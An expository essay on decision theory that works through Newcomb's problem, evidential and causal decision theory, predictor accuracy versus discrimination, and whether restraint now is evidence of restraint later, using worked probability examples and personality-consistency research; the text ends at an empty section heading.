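# Whether a Predictor's Track Record Can Make a Present Decision Evidence About a Later Action

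## What it means for a present choice to be evidence about a later one

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose when she does not know what will happen. Under its standard rule, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adds up the products, and chooses the act with the highest total, or expected value. The rule does not specify which probabilities she should use. Studying makes a student more likely to pass an exam because it helps her pass. Other acts are signs of an outcome but do not help cause it, and philosophers have disagreed since the 1960s about whether such signs should count in a choice.

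The disagreement matters to anyone who faces similar choices at different times. Someone who turns down a drink tonight may be more likely to turn one down next week. Tonight's refusal may help cause next week's. Or both may come from her temperament, which a good judge of people could have read in advance, and tonight's refusal may have no effect on next week's. Even then, on learning that she had refused tonight, she could reasonably think herself more likely to refuse next week. Whether that gives her any reason to refuse tonight is a hard question, and most of the tools for answering it come from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

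### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960. Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asking them to imagine a being with a long record of correct predictions about people's choices. In the usual version, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). The being has already predicted her choice, and it put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing. She knows all of this except which prediction it made.

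| | The being predicted one-boxing | The being predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two theories of rational choice give opposite advice here. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that she should choose the act on whose performance she expects the best outcome. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that she should choose the act she expects to bring about the best outcome, and should ignore whatever the act merely indicates. Gallow, in *Newcomb’s Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a collection of essays on the puzzle, puts the two formulas side by side. Let A be an act, let each S be a possible state of the world that the act does not causally affect, and let V measure how good it is for A and S to hold together. Then:

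EDT: value of A = sum over all S of P(S | A) × V(S and A)

CDT: value of A = sum over all S of P(S) × V(S and A)

P(S | A) is the probability of the state given the act. The philosopher Armendt traces the EDT formula to Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory. The two formulas differ only in that EDT lets the probability of a state vary with the act, even when the act doesn't influence the state.

Suppose that the being is 90 per cent reliable, so that the probability of a correct prediction is 0.9 whichever act she chooses. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, work through the EDT sums:

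- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

EDT therefore favours one-boxing by $799,000. For CDT, let p be her probability, before she acts, that the million is in the box. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the being's reliability doesn't affect the comparison.

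The EDT sums use the probability of a prediction given her choice. But Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with the observation that "right 90 per cent of the time" could just as naturally mean the probability of a choice given the prediction, and that neither figure entails the other.

The theories can disagree even when the predictor is not very accurate. Gallow's version uses a predictor who is right only 60 per cent of the time. With the two boxes above, EDT then assigns an expected value of $600,000 to one-boxing and $401,000 to two-boxing. The result depends on the difference between the probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing, which is 0.8 for the 90 per cent predictor and 0.2 for the 60 per cent predictor. EDT favours one-boxing whenever this difference times $1,000,000 exceeds the $1,000 that one-boxing gives up, so any difference above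 0.001 is enough.

The case for one-boxing is that one-boxers almost always leave rich. Two-boxers reply that the contents are already settled. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates their argument with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the chooser to do well. The friend will signal her to take both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full, so she knows the advice without hearing it. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells responds to the point about wealth with a game in which an observer fills the box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box, one-boxers will get rich in that game too, but their wealth comes from the opportunity the observer gave them, and each of them gives up $1,000 by not taking both boxes. Wells thinks the same is true of Newcomb's problem. Committed one-boxers disagree,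 and the dispute remains unresolved after more than fifty years.

### The evidential link and its strength

A later action can take the place of the million. Here, a later action is an act by the same person at a later time that she cannot perform or fix now. If she could fix it now, it would be part of her present choice. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a commentary on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, holds that a person directly controls only what she does at the present choice point and should treat her future acts like the acts of another agent.

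An evidential link holds between a present choice and a later action when the choice changes the probability of the action without causing it. For a choice between restraint and indulgence, the strength of the link is

d = P(later restraint | restraint now) − P(later restraint | indulgence now)

If d is 0, the present choice carries no information about the later one. If d is 1, it settles the matter completely. A negative d would mean that restraint now is a bad sign for later. (Where the present choice also has some causal influence, this difference mixes influence with evidence, and the two have to come apart again before anyone applies CDT.)

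A coin of unknown bias is a good model of how one choice can be evidence about another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* points out that heads on one toss is evidence of heads on the next, although the first toss does not influence the second. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 10 per cent of the time, and someone draws one without looking. If it lands heads, the probability that she holds the heads-prone coin rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After tails it would be 0.18. So d for the two tosses is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, and all of it comes from the coin's bias, which is a common cause, meaning an earlier factor that influences both events. A character trait could likewise be a common cause of two acts of restraint.

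A present choice can be evidence about a later one without a strange predictor. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a prisoner who may get the same offer in two rounds, with his memory erased after each. He is certain that he would decide the same way every time he got the offer, so his choice in one round is conclusive evidence about his choice in the other, if he gets the offer there too. The only prediction involved is an ordinary one that he makes about himself.

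A later action differs from the contents of the box in that it has not happened yet. Gallow mentions Calvinist believers, for whom resisting temptation is a sign of a place in heaven that God settled long ago. In that case and in Newcomb's, the choice is evidence about something in the past, which is much of why CDT's advice feels natural. But CDT does not require this. Isaacs and Levinstein divide the world into factors causally downstream of an act and factors upstream of it, and by "upstream" they mean only "not downstream". A future act that the present choice does not influence is therefore upstream, and CDT holds its probability fixed, just as it does the probability that the box contains the million. It is harder, though, to be sure that a present choice has no influence on a later act than on a past prediction, because people often affect their own later conduct.

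### Restraint now and restraint later

Consider a person who must choose between restraint and indulgence now and who knows that she will face the same choice again later. Restraint now costs her 1. Later restraint is worth 2 to her, as she judges things now. (When the time comes she may well see it differently, which is why she cannot take it for granted.) Counting indulgence on both occasions as 0, the outcomes are these:

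| | Later restraint | Later indulgence |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint now | 1 | −1 |
| Indulgence now | 2 | 0 |

Under EDT, restraint now is worth 2 × P(later restraint | restraint now) − 1, and indulgence now is worth 2 × P(later restraint | indulgence now). The difference is 2d − 1, where d is the first probability minus the second, so EDT favours restraint only if d exceeds 0.5.

Let q be the probability of later restraint, which by assumption her present choice does not affect. Under CDT, restraint now is worth 2q − 1 and indulgence now is worth 2q, so indulgence is better by exactly 1 for any q and any d, even d = 1.

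Some values show how the threshold works:

| P(later restraint), given restraint now | P(later restraint), given indulgence now | d | EDT: restraint | EDT: indulgence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

People tend to get the bottom row wrong. She is very likely to restrain herself later, but EDT still favours indulging now because she is nearly as likely to restrain herself later if she indulges. Being confident about the later action doesn't mean that its probability differs much between the two present choices.

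The threshold is also much higher in the restraint example than in Newcomb's problem. The gap d has to exceed the value lost by the present act divided by the value of what the act indicates. That ratio is 0.001 for the boxes (1,000 to 1,000,000) and 0.5 for the restraint example (1 to 2). A gap of 0.2 is therefore plenty for one-boxing but much too small for the restraint example, so finding one-boxing obvious is not enough to show that someone should turn down the drink.

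The four outcomes rank in the same order as those each player faces in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, two isolated people each do better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but if neither cooperates, both do worse than if both had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a version with psychological twins who know that they think alike. One twin's cooperation is good evidence of the other's but does not cause it, because the two have no contact. A person and her later self are alike in much the same way, but they are in contact, so the present choice may cause the later one, contrary to what the verdict for CDT assumes.

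### Four ways a present choice can cause a later one

Restraint tonight may make restraint next week easier by forming a habit. Among current theories of willpower, Ainslie (2007), in *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?*, lists one in which it resembles an organ that grows stronger with practice and tires with overuse. If that theory is right, tonight's restraint might either build up the strength needed next week or use it up.

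**Making a commitment.** She might promise a friend that she will stay sober, so that she would lose some of the friend's respect if she lapsed next week. Gold (2013), in *Team Reasoning, Framing, and Self-Control*, describes a standard picture in decision theory on which self-control can only work this way, with the present self changing later selves' incentives or options. CDT allows such commitments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a causal decision theorist can approve of cultivating a disposition to one-box before the prediction, since the disposition would lead the predictor to fill the box, and still regard one-boxing itself as irrational.

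**Changing later options.** She could empty the drinks cabinet, which makes later restraint more likely because there is less to drink. Gallow discusses a subtler case, in which a predictor who is right 60 per cent of the time poisons whichever of two vials the predictor expects a person to pick. The person can pay a small sum now to have the choice made by a coin toss, which the predictor cannot foresee, or leave herself to pick later. Leaving herself to pick causes her to face a 60 per cent chance of poison instead of 50 per cent with the coin, which is a reason against doing so under CDT.

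**Changing what she will later know or remember.** Isaacs and Levinstein describe a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the person pays them $1. A follower of EDT will take both boxes if she sees the contents and only the opaque box if she doesn't, so paying changes her later choice by keeping her from learning the contents. Remembering a present choice can also affect later ones. Ainslie holds that people treat a present choice as a test case for a series of later ones, and that a lapse makes them trust their own resolutions less, which makes later restraint harder.

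That last route is the easiest to mistake for an evidential link, because it starts with the person treating her choice as evidence. But if she slips next week because she remembers tonight's lapse and has lost heart, tonight's lapse was among the causes. We can separate influence from evidence by imagining that something outside her, such as a coin toss, had settled what she did tonight. Whatever difference tonight's act would still make to next week is influence, and any part of d that would vanish is only evidence, because an act settled by a coin toss wouldn't reflect her character. The test is rough, since an act that a coin forced on her might build less of a habit than one she chose.

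In real cases, d will often be partly causal and partly evidential. Suppose that d is 0.8 and that 0.3 of it comes from habit and memory. EDT counts all of it and favours restraint by 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. CDT counts only the causal part and favours indulgence by 0.4, since 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4. Both theories would favour restraint only if the causal part exceeded 0.5. Doubt about the causal structure enters the calculation in the same way. Schmidtz and Wright think that a person who cannot rule out an influence on the opaque box has reason to take that box alone, and with a million at stake against a thousand, even a slight suspicion is enough. In the restraint example, a slight suspicion is not enough. If she thinks it equally likely that a d of 0.8 is entirely causal or entirely evidential, the expected causal influence is 0.4, and CDT still favours indulgence.

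### Three separate questions

Whether an evidential link should move her depends on three things that are easy to run together.

Whether the link exists at all is a question of fact about people, or about a particular person and whoever predicts her. The stability of character or a predictor's track record could be evidence for it, though estimating d from such a record takes some care.

The link may disappear once everything she knows is taken into account. In the bag of coins example, once someone tells her which coin she holds, the result of one toss no longer changes the probability of the next, and d falls from 0.64 to 0. Knowledge of the bias "screens off" one toss from the other. Wells makes the same point about the blue-eyed players. A player's taking one box is evidence of blue eyes to a stranger who cannot see them, but she already knows her eye colour and learns nothing about it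 from her choice. According to Gallow, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez thinks that all realistic cases are like this, because a person can gather the available information about a prediction before she decides, and then her act tells her nothing new about it.

EDT and CDT disagree about whether the link, if it remains, should count in her choice. Schmidtz and Wright retell a case of Nozick's about a man, Joe, whose father is either Stu or Tom. Stu had a heritable disease that goes with a genetic leaning towards academic life. Joe would like to be an academic, but wonders whether to become an athlete because that would be a sign that Tom is his father. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on such grounds. A defender of EDT can try to answer that Joe's known liking for academic work is already evidence that Stu is his father, and that his choice of career adds none. The dispute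 is then again about whether the link remains. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) also distinguishes evidence about what one will do from reasons for doing it, which raises a doubt about whether a person who is still deciding can treat her own act as evidence at all.

Almost any combination of answers is possible. A causal decision theorist may grant that her restraint tonight is excellent evidence of restraint next week, even given everything she knows about herself, and still have the drink. An evidential decision theorist may also have the drink, because she knows her own character so well that tonight's choice gives her no further evidence about next week. The d in 2d − 1 should therefore be the agent's own value at the moment of choice. An observer with less information may reasonably have a larger value.

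## What a predictor's track record shows about two choices by the same person

Suppose a person learns that a predictor who has usually been right about other people has forecast both what she will do tonight and what she will do next week. Several further conditions must hold before that track record supports the conclusion that restraint tonight would make restraint next week more likely.

### Accuracy and discrimination

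A predictor's accuracy is the share of predictions that came true, and it can be high even when the predictions carry no information. If 95 per cent of people indulge, a predictor who always forecasts indulgence is right 95 per cent of the time. The forecast is the same for everyone, so nobody's choice is evidence of what the predictor forecast for her. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who expected everyone to two-box would leave the opaque box empty every time. One-boxing would then yield nothing and two-boxing $1,000, so EDT and CDT would both favour two-boxing.

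Weather forecasters ran into this in 1884. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, tells how Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps spent three months forecasting whether tornadoes would occur in each of 18 districts. His results came out as follows:

| | Tornado occurred | No tornado occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 |

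Finley's tornado forecasts were right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6 per cent. Within two months G. K. Gilbert pointed out that anyone could have scored 98.2 per cent by forecasting "no tornado" every time.

Finley's forecasts still had some value, as shown by a measure the logician C. S. Peirce proposed later that year. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast (28 of 51, or 55 per cent) and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which Finley had forecast one (72 of 2,752, or under 3 per cent), which gives 0.523. Someone who always forecasts "no tornado" scores 0. The measure captures discrimination, meaning how much forecasts differ between cases with different outcomes.

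The table also shows that the two readings of accuracy Levi distinguished can differ widely. Finley forecast 55 per cent of the tornadoes that occurred, so the probability of a forecast given a tornado was 0.55. But 72 per cent of his tornado forecasts were false alarms, according to *Finley Tornados*, a page from the Australian weather research centre CAWCR, so the probability of a tornado given a forecast was only 0.28.

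In Newcomb's problem, discrimination is the probability of the million given one-boxing minus its probability given two-boxing. This difference determines which choice EDT favours. If the predictor is right about a share a of one-boxers and a share b of two-boxers, discrimination is a + b − 1. It is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 for a predictor who always forecasts two-boxing, and 2r − 1 for one who is right about each group with the same probability r.

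Descriptions of Newcomb's problem often assume that the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, introduce a predictor who "has been right in 99% of previous cases". They then give a one-boxer a 99 per cent chance of the million and a two-boxer a 99 per cent chance of an empty box. Those figures follow from the track record only if the predictor was about as accurate with one kind of person as with the other. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, model a predictor whose probability of being right is above one half and is the same given either choice. They prove that the choice and the prediction can then be independent only if one of the choices is certain.

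When someone knows only a predictor's overall accuracy, the mix of people in the record limits how misleading that figure can be. Discrimination is lowest when all the errors fall on the smaller group, so it is at least 1 − e/s, where e is the overall error rate and s is the smaller group's share of the record. According to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0 per cent of professional philosophers in a 2020 survey favoured two-boxing and 31.2 per cent favoured one-boxing, so one-boxers were about 44 per cent of those who took a side. If those philosophers would act as they answered, a predictor who was right about 90 per cent of them would have a discrimination of at least 0.77. But if only 5 per cent of the people in a record are one-boxers, a predictor with 95 per cent accuracy could have a discrimination of zero.

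### Inference from a finite record

A short record leaves the predictor's true accuracy uncertain. Laplace's rule of succession is the usual starting point for estimating the chance that the next prediction will be right. If a person starts by treating every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and the predictor is then right s times out of n, that chance is (s + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 correct predictions out of 20, it is 21/22, or about 95 per cent.

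Her estimate of discrimination depends on who those 20 people were. She can apply the rule separately to the people who restrained themselves and to the people who indulged:

| People who restrained themselves | People who indulged | Estimated accuracy, restrained | Estimated accuracy, indulged | Estimated discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 19 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
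| 0 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

All three records are perfect, but the figure in the bottom row is too high. That record includes nobody who restrained herself, so the 0.50 comes entirely from the starting assumption. A predictor who always forecasts indulgence would have produced the same 20 hits, and anyone who takes that possibility seriously should use a figure well below 0.45. She would learn more from a handful of correct forecasts of restraint than from another hundred correct forecasts of indulgence.

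Laplace's rule also assumes that she is looking at a representative sample of the predictor's work. If about a million people each guess 20 choices by tossing a coin, on average about one will get all 20 right, because the chance of doing so is 1 in 1,048,576. Someone who hears only about that person will see a perfect record with no skill behind it. A milder problem arises when a predictor declines difficult cases. The record may then reflect real accuracy, but only for people who are easy to predict.

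The record's value as evidence about her also depends on whether the people in it were like her. MacDermott and colleagues describe how someone could estimate the probabilities that EDT needs by watching similar agents face the same problem and recording what they observed, what they did and how they fared. What they observed matters because she knows the track record, and the people in it may not have known it. Suppose the earlier subjects had never heard of the predictor and decided on impulse whether to drink. The predictor may be excellent at reading impulses. She, by contrast, is working out whether d exceeds 0.5, and her choice may depend on the answer. A record of impulsive people is weak evidence about her unless it also includes people who reasoned from the record, or there is some other reason to think the predictor can foresee such reasoning.

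Sometimes there is such a ground. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, point out that someone who has the source code of a deterministic computer program can predict its choice perfectly, however the program reasons. A coin works the other way. If the subject can let an unpredictable coin decide for her, a record built on people who had no coin gives no reason to think the predictor can foresee which way she will go. (The predictor might still foresee that she will toss it.)

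Oesterheld and Conitzer also mention a real predictor, a program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people online by predicting their next move. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 per cent more often than it lost. That is about 62 per cent of the rounds that somebody won, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Luck can't explain that difference over so many rounds. Players also have every reason to be unpredictable in this game, so the record covers people who were trying to avoid prediction. However, it is an average over all players, and someone who is unusually good at mixing her moves could be much harder to predict than the average player.

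### Separate predictions of two choices

Suppose now that the predictor discriminates well on each occasion. The two choices may still have nothing to do with each other.

Suppose a predictor forecast what each of 400 people would do on one evening and on another a week later. 100 people restrained themselves on both evenings, 100 only on the first, 100 only on the second and 100 on neither. In each of these four groups, the predictor's forecasts for each evening were right for 90 per cent of the people. Its accuracy is therefore 90 per cent and its discrimination 0.8 on both evenings. But 100 of the 200 people who restrained themselves on the first evening also did so on the second, as did 100 of the 200 who indulged on the first. So d = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

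This could easily happen if people drink for reasons particular to the evening, such as a bad day at work or an old friend's visit, and the predictor is well informed about each evening. Accuracy relates each choice only to its own forecast, so to infer one choice from the other, she also needs to know how the forecasts are related.

Let g be the probability that the predictor forecast restraint for next week given a forecast of restraint for tonight, minus the same probability given a forecast of indulgence for tonight. Suppose that both forecasts are equally common on each evening, that each is right with probability r, and that each act depends on everything else in the story only through its own forecast. Then

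d = (2r − 1) × g × (2r − 1)

In the record of 400 people, g and d are both 0. If r is 0.9, d is 0.32 when g is 0.5, and it passes the 0.5 that EDT requires in the running example of restraint only when g is above 0.78. She can find g only by comparing the two forecasts for each person. If the record also shows what each person did on both evenings, she can ignore the forecasts and estimate d from those acts.

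Sometimes the predictor forecasts only the later choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a seller who predicts with 75 per cent accuracy what a buyer will choose on Tuesday, but doesn't try to predict whether the buyer will pay on Monday to avoid Tuesday's offer. The seller's accuracy about Tuesday's choice is therefore no reason to treat Monday's choice as evidence about it.

### One prediction that covers both choices

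A link follows more directly if a single prediction covers both choices. Suppose the predictor judges each person to be either a restrained type or an indulgent type, and that each of her two choices fits this judgement with probability r. Suppose also that the two judgements are equally common, and that the errors are independent given the judgement: once we know what the predictor judged, whether one choice fits makes no difference to whether the other does. The strength of the link then follows in four steps:

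1. If she restrains herself tonight, the probability that the predictor judged her restrained is r, and the probability that the predictor judged her indulgent is 1 − r.
2. A person judged restrained will restrain herself later with probability r, and a person judged indulgent will do so with probability 1 − r. The probability of later restraint given restraint now is therefore r² + (1 − r)².
3. If she indulges tonight, the weights on the two judgements swap, and the probability of later restraint is (1 − r) × r + r × (1 − r), or 2r(1 − r).
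4. Subtracting gives d = r² − 2r(1 − r) + (1 − r)² = (2r − 1)².

At 90 per cent accuracy, the two probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18, and d is 0.64. These figures are the same as for the bag of coins because the judgement has the same role as the coin's bias. At 75 per cent accuracy, the probabilities are 0.625 and 0.375, and d is 0.25.

The link weakens so quickly because the evidence has to pass through two imperfect steps, from tonight's choice to the judgement and from the judgement to next week's choice. Each step has a strength of 2r − 1, and the strengths multiply. Newcomb's problem involves only one such step, because the money depends on the prediction itself. A 75 per cent predictor gives a difference of 0.5 in that problem, which is 500 times what EDT needs to favour one-boxing. In the restraint example, the same predictor gives a d of only 0.25, half the required value of 0.5. For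 d to exceed 0.5, r must exceed about 0.854.

The assumption that the two judgements are equally common also matters. Roche, in *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support*, sets out a proof by Tomoji Shogenji that covers the general case. Let x be restraint tonight, y the judgement that she is restrained, and z restraint next week. If y screens off x from z, and so does the absence of y, then

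P(z | x) − P(z) = [P(z | y) − P(z)] × [P(y | x) − P(y)] / [1 − P(y)]

With even odds and r at 0.9, this gives 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.32, which takes the probability of later restraint from 0.5 to 0.82. The same reasoning gives d as a product:

d = [P(y | x) − P(y | not x)] × [P(z | y) − P(z | not y)]

The first factor is the predictor's discrimination on tonight's choice. If it is 0, the prediction does not link the two choices, however accurate the predictor is.

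Suppose the predictor judges only one person in ten to be restrained, and that choices still fit the judgement 90 per cent of the time. Half the people who restrain themselves on a given evening are then correctly judged restrained, and the other half are indulgent people having an unusual night. The first factor falls to 0.49 and the second stays at 0.8, so d is 0.39. EDT would favour indulging, even though the predictor is as accurate as before.

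The predictor's errors about a person's two choices may also depend on each other. If each choice fits the judgement with probability r, the chance that at least one doesn't fit is at most 2(1 − r), so both fit with probability at least 2r − 1. Two choices that fit the same judgement agree with each other, so the probability of agreement is also at least 2r − 1. When the judgements are equally common, d is twice the probability of agreement minus 1, so it is at least 4r − 3. It can be as high as 1 if the predictor is always either right about both of a person's choices or wrong about both.

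| Accuracy (r) | d if errors are independent | Lowest possible d |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

At 75 per cent accuracy, the two choices are guaranteed to agree only half the time, which is no better than chance. Agreement would be that low if the predictor were wrong about a quarter of people tonight and an entirely different quarter next week. For EDT to favour restraint regardless of how the errors are distributed, r must exceed 0.875. That is only slightly above the 0.854 needed when the errors are independent, so assuming independence matters little in the running example if the predictor is very accurate.

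### A prediction that supports both choices without linking them

These results depend on what the prediction is about. A judgement of a person's type concerns each choice separately, but a predictor might instead forecast something about the two evenings together, such as whether the person will indulge at least once. Suppose such a predictor is never wrong, and that of 100 people, 50 indulge on neither evening, 25 only tonight and 25 only next week.

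Indulging tonight then raises the probability that the predictor forecast at least one indulgence from 0.5 to 1. That forecast raises the probability of indulging next week from 0.25 to 0.5. But nobody who indulges tonight also indulges next week, so indulging tonight lowers the probability of indulging next week to 0. The probability of restraint next week is 50/75, or about 0.67, after restraint tonight and 1 after indulgence tonight. So d is about −0.33, and restraint tonight is evidence against restraint next week. Under EDT, restraint tonight is worth 0.33 and indulgence is worth 2.

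In probability theory, one claim supports another if it raises the other's probability, and support in this sense is not transitive. Roche illustrates this with a card drawn at random, with the same probabilities as the two evenings. The claim that the card is a heart supports the claim that it is red, and the claim that it is red supports the claim that it is a diamond, but no heart is a diamond. The step-by-step inference fails because the middle claim doesn't screen off the first from the last. Among red cards, learning that the card is a heart still lowers the probability of a diamond from one half to zero. Douven (2011), in *Further Results on the Intransitivity of Evidential Support*, considered a plausible way of strengthening the usual definition and found that support was still not transitive.

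She doesn't need full screening off, though. Roche proves that support carries through as long as the first claim never counts against the last once we know whether the middle claim is true, though it may count in favour. In one of his examples, your reliable daughter tells you that the neighbour's new car is a Ferrari. Her report makes it likely that the car is a sports car, and would still be some evidence of that even if she had got the make wrong. Similarly, if the predictor judged someone indulgent and she then restrains herself, her restraint may show something about her that the predictor missed, which makes restraint next week more likely too. The "at least once" forecast violates even this weaker condition.

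The example is plausible. A person who allows herself one night of drinking a fortnight, and nearly always takes it, would be very predictable. Her restraint tonight would mean that she had not yet used her allowance. So if she hears only that a predictor "foresaw both choices", she cannot even tell whether restraint tonight is a good or a bad sign.

### The prediction as a symptom

The reasoning so far links the two choices through the prediction, but this does not imply that the prediction influences either of them. A track record cannot show whether it does, because it records only how often each prediction went with each choice. Wolpert and Benford show that one can write the same joint probabilities as P(choice) × P(prediction | choice) or as P(prediction) × P(choice | prediction). Neither form establishes what causes what.

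In a causal diagram, each variable is a point, and an arrow from one to another means that the first directly influences the second. MacDermott and colleagues observe that in Newcomb's problem, an arrow between choice and prediction would be wrong in either direction. The choice comes too late to influence the prediction, and changing a prediction that the person hasn't seen would not change what she does. They add a variable for her predisposition, with arrows to both the prediction and the choice. In a more detailed version, the rule by which she decides influences both instead.

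With two choices, the simplest diagram of this kind has three arrows:

- predisposition → prediction
- predisposition → present choice
- predisposition → later action

The predisposition causes both choices and the prediction. The present choice can therefore be evidence about the predisposition, and so about the later action, without relying on the prediction. In the record of 400 people, by contrast, each evening's choice had its own cause, and no variable directly affected both choices.

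The diagram also shows when the formula (2r − 1)² understates the link between the two choices. Suppose that restrained and indulgent predispositions are equally common, that each choice follows the predisposition 90 per cent of the time, independently of the other choice, and that the predictor reads the predisposition correctly 80 per cent of the time. The predictor is then right about each choice with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the formula gives a d of 0.23. But the link that the predisposition creates between the choices has a strength of (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. The formula understates it by treating the predictor's errors as independent, when a predictor who misreads someone's predisposition will tend to be wrong about both choices. If the predictor's information about the choices comes only from their common cause, (2r − 1)² is the minimum strength of the link, and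 a mediocre record may reflect a poor predictor rather than a weak link.

In Newcomb's problem, someone who can see what is in the opaque box learns nothing more about the money from her choice, so EDT favours taking both boxes. Seeing the prediction has less effect in the restraint example, because what the person cares about there depends on her predisposition, which a fallible prediction reveals only in part. With the figures above, learning the prediction before she chooses would reduce d from 0.64 to about 0.53, while learning her predisposition would reduce it to 0.

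In the diagrams of MacDermott and colleagues, EDT and CDT differ by one arrow, which runs from predisposition to present choice. EDT keeps the arrow, and CDT removes it, as if a coin toss had determined what she did tonight. Estimating the probabilities that CDT needs would require an experiment that randomly assigned people to restraint or indulgence in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. An ordinary track record contains no such assignments, so by itself it cannot show how much of d is causal.

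If someone burned the predictor's notes before anyone read them, the three-arrow diagram would lose one arrow, but d would stay the same. The track record would then matter only as evidence that people have predispositions stable enough to shape both choices. Observing the same people on several occasions could show this without any predictor.

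## Personality and past behaviour as a link between choices

A person's character can connect her two choices without any predictor, just as a coin's bias connects two tosses. Suppose that each person has a long-run rate of restraint, the share of evenings like tonight on which she would turn down the drink, and that her choices are independent given that rate.

The strength of this link depends on how much people differ. Let m be the average rate in the population, and let v be the variance of the rates, which is their average squared distance from m. Then d follows in three steps:

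1. The probability of restraint on both evenings is the average of the squared rates, m² + v. Dividing by m, the probability of restraint tonight, gives P(later restraint | restraint now) = m + v/m.
2. The probability of indulgence tonight and restraint next week is m − m² − v. Dividing by 1 − m gives P(later restraint | indulgence now) = m − v/(1 − m).
3. Subtracting gives d = v / [m(1 − m)].

If everyone had the same rate, d would be 0, even if that rate were 95 per cent. In the bag of coins, the rates are 0.9 and 0.1, so m is 0.5, v is 0.16 and d is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64, as before.

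Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*, report the psychologist Icek Ajzen's argument that it doesn't help to say a person is on time because she is punctual, since being punctual just means being on time. That may be a fair complaint about explaining behaviour by character, but the formula for d requires only that people's rates differ, whether because of their genes, their upbringing or the distance to the nearest pub. The reason matters more for CDT, because if people's rates differ only because of what they have done before, tonight's choice may help to set next week's rate.

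### How consistent people are

In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed the research on whether people behave alike in different situations. By his later account, researchers since Hartshorne and May, who studied conscientiousness in schoolchildren in the 1920s, had expected people to keep much the same rank order across situations, so that the child who was most honest in one test would be among the most honest in another. Mischel concluded that they had been looking for consistency in the wrong places.

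Researchers usually measure consistency across situations with the correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when people who do more of something in one situation tend to do more of it in the other. A textbook chapter, W. W. Norton's *The Person-Situation Debate*, gives the claim that started the dispute, which is that correlations between behaviour in different situations seldom exceed 0.30, or at most 0.40.

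For two yes-or-no choices with the same overall rate of restraint, the correlation and d are the same number. If that rate is 50 per cent, a correlation of 0.3 means that 65 per cent of the people who restrain themselves tonight will do so next week, against 35 per cent of those who indulge. Under EDT, restraint in the running example is then worth 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.3 and indulgence 2 × 0.35 = 0.7, so indulgence is the better choice. A correlation of 0.4 would narrow the gap but not close it. People's rates would have to differ a lot to produce even a d of 0.3. For instance, half the population might restrain themselves on 77 per cent of evenings and the other half on 23 per cent.

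The W. W. Norton chapter argues that 0.40 is not a small correlation. By the same conversion, it lets someone predict behaviour correctly 70 per cent of the time when chance would give 50, which is good enough for an employer choosing whom to train. Some famous experiments on the power of situations, including Stanley Milgram's on obedience, also found effects equivalent to about 0.40. This is a good defence of personality research, but the drinker needs a d above 0.5, which is a different standard from the employer's.

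The conversion is also rough because many of these studies measured scores or amounts of behaviour, not single yes-or-no choices, and because some kinds of behaviour are steadier than others. According to the same chapter, how loudly a person talks is likely to be consistent across situations, whereas attempts to impress someone depend more on the circumstances. Accepting or refusing a drink in company may also depend more on the circumstances.

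### Single acts and averages

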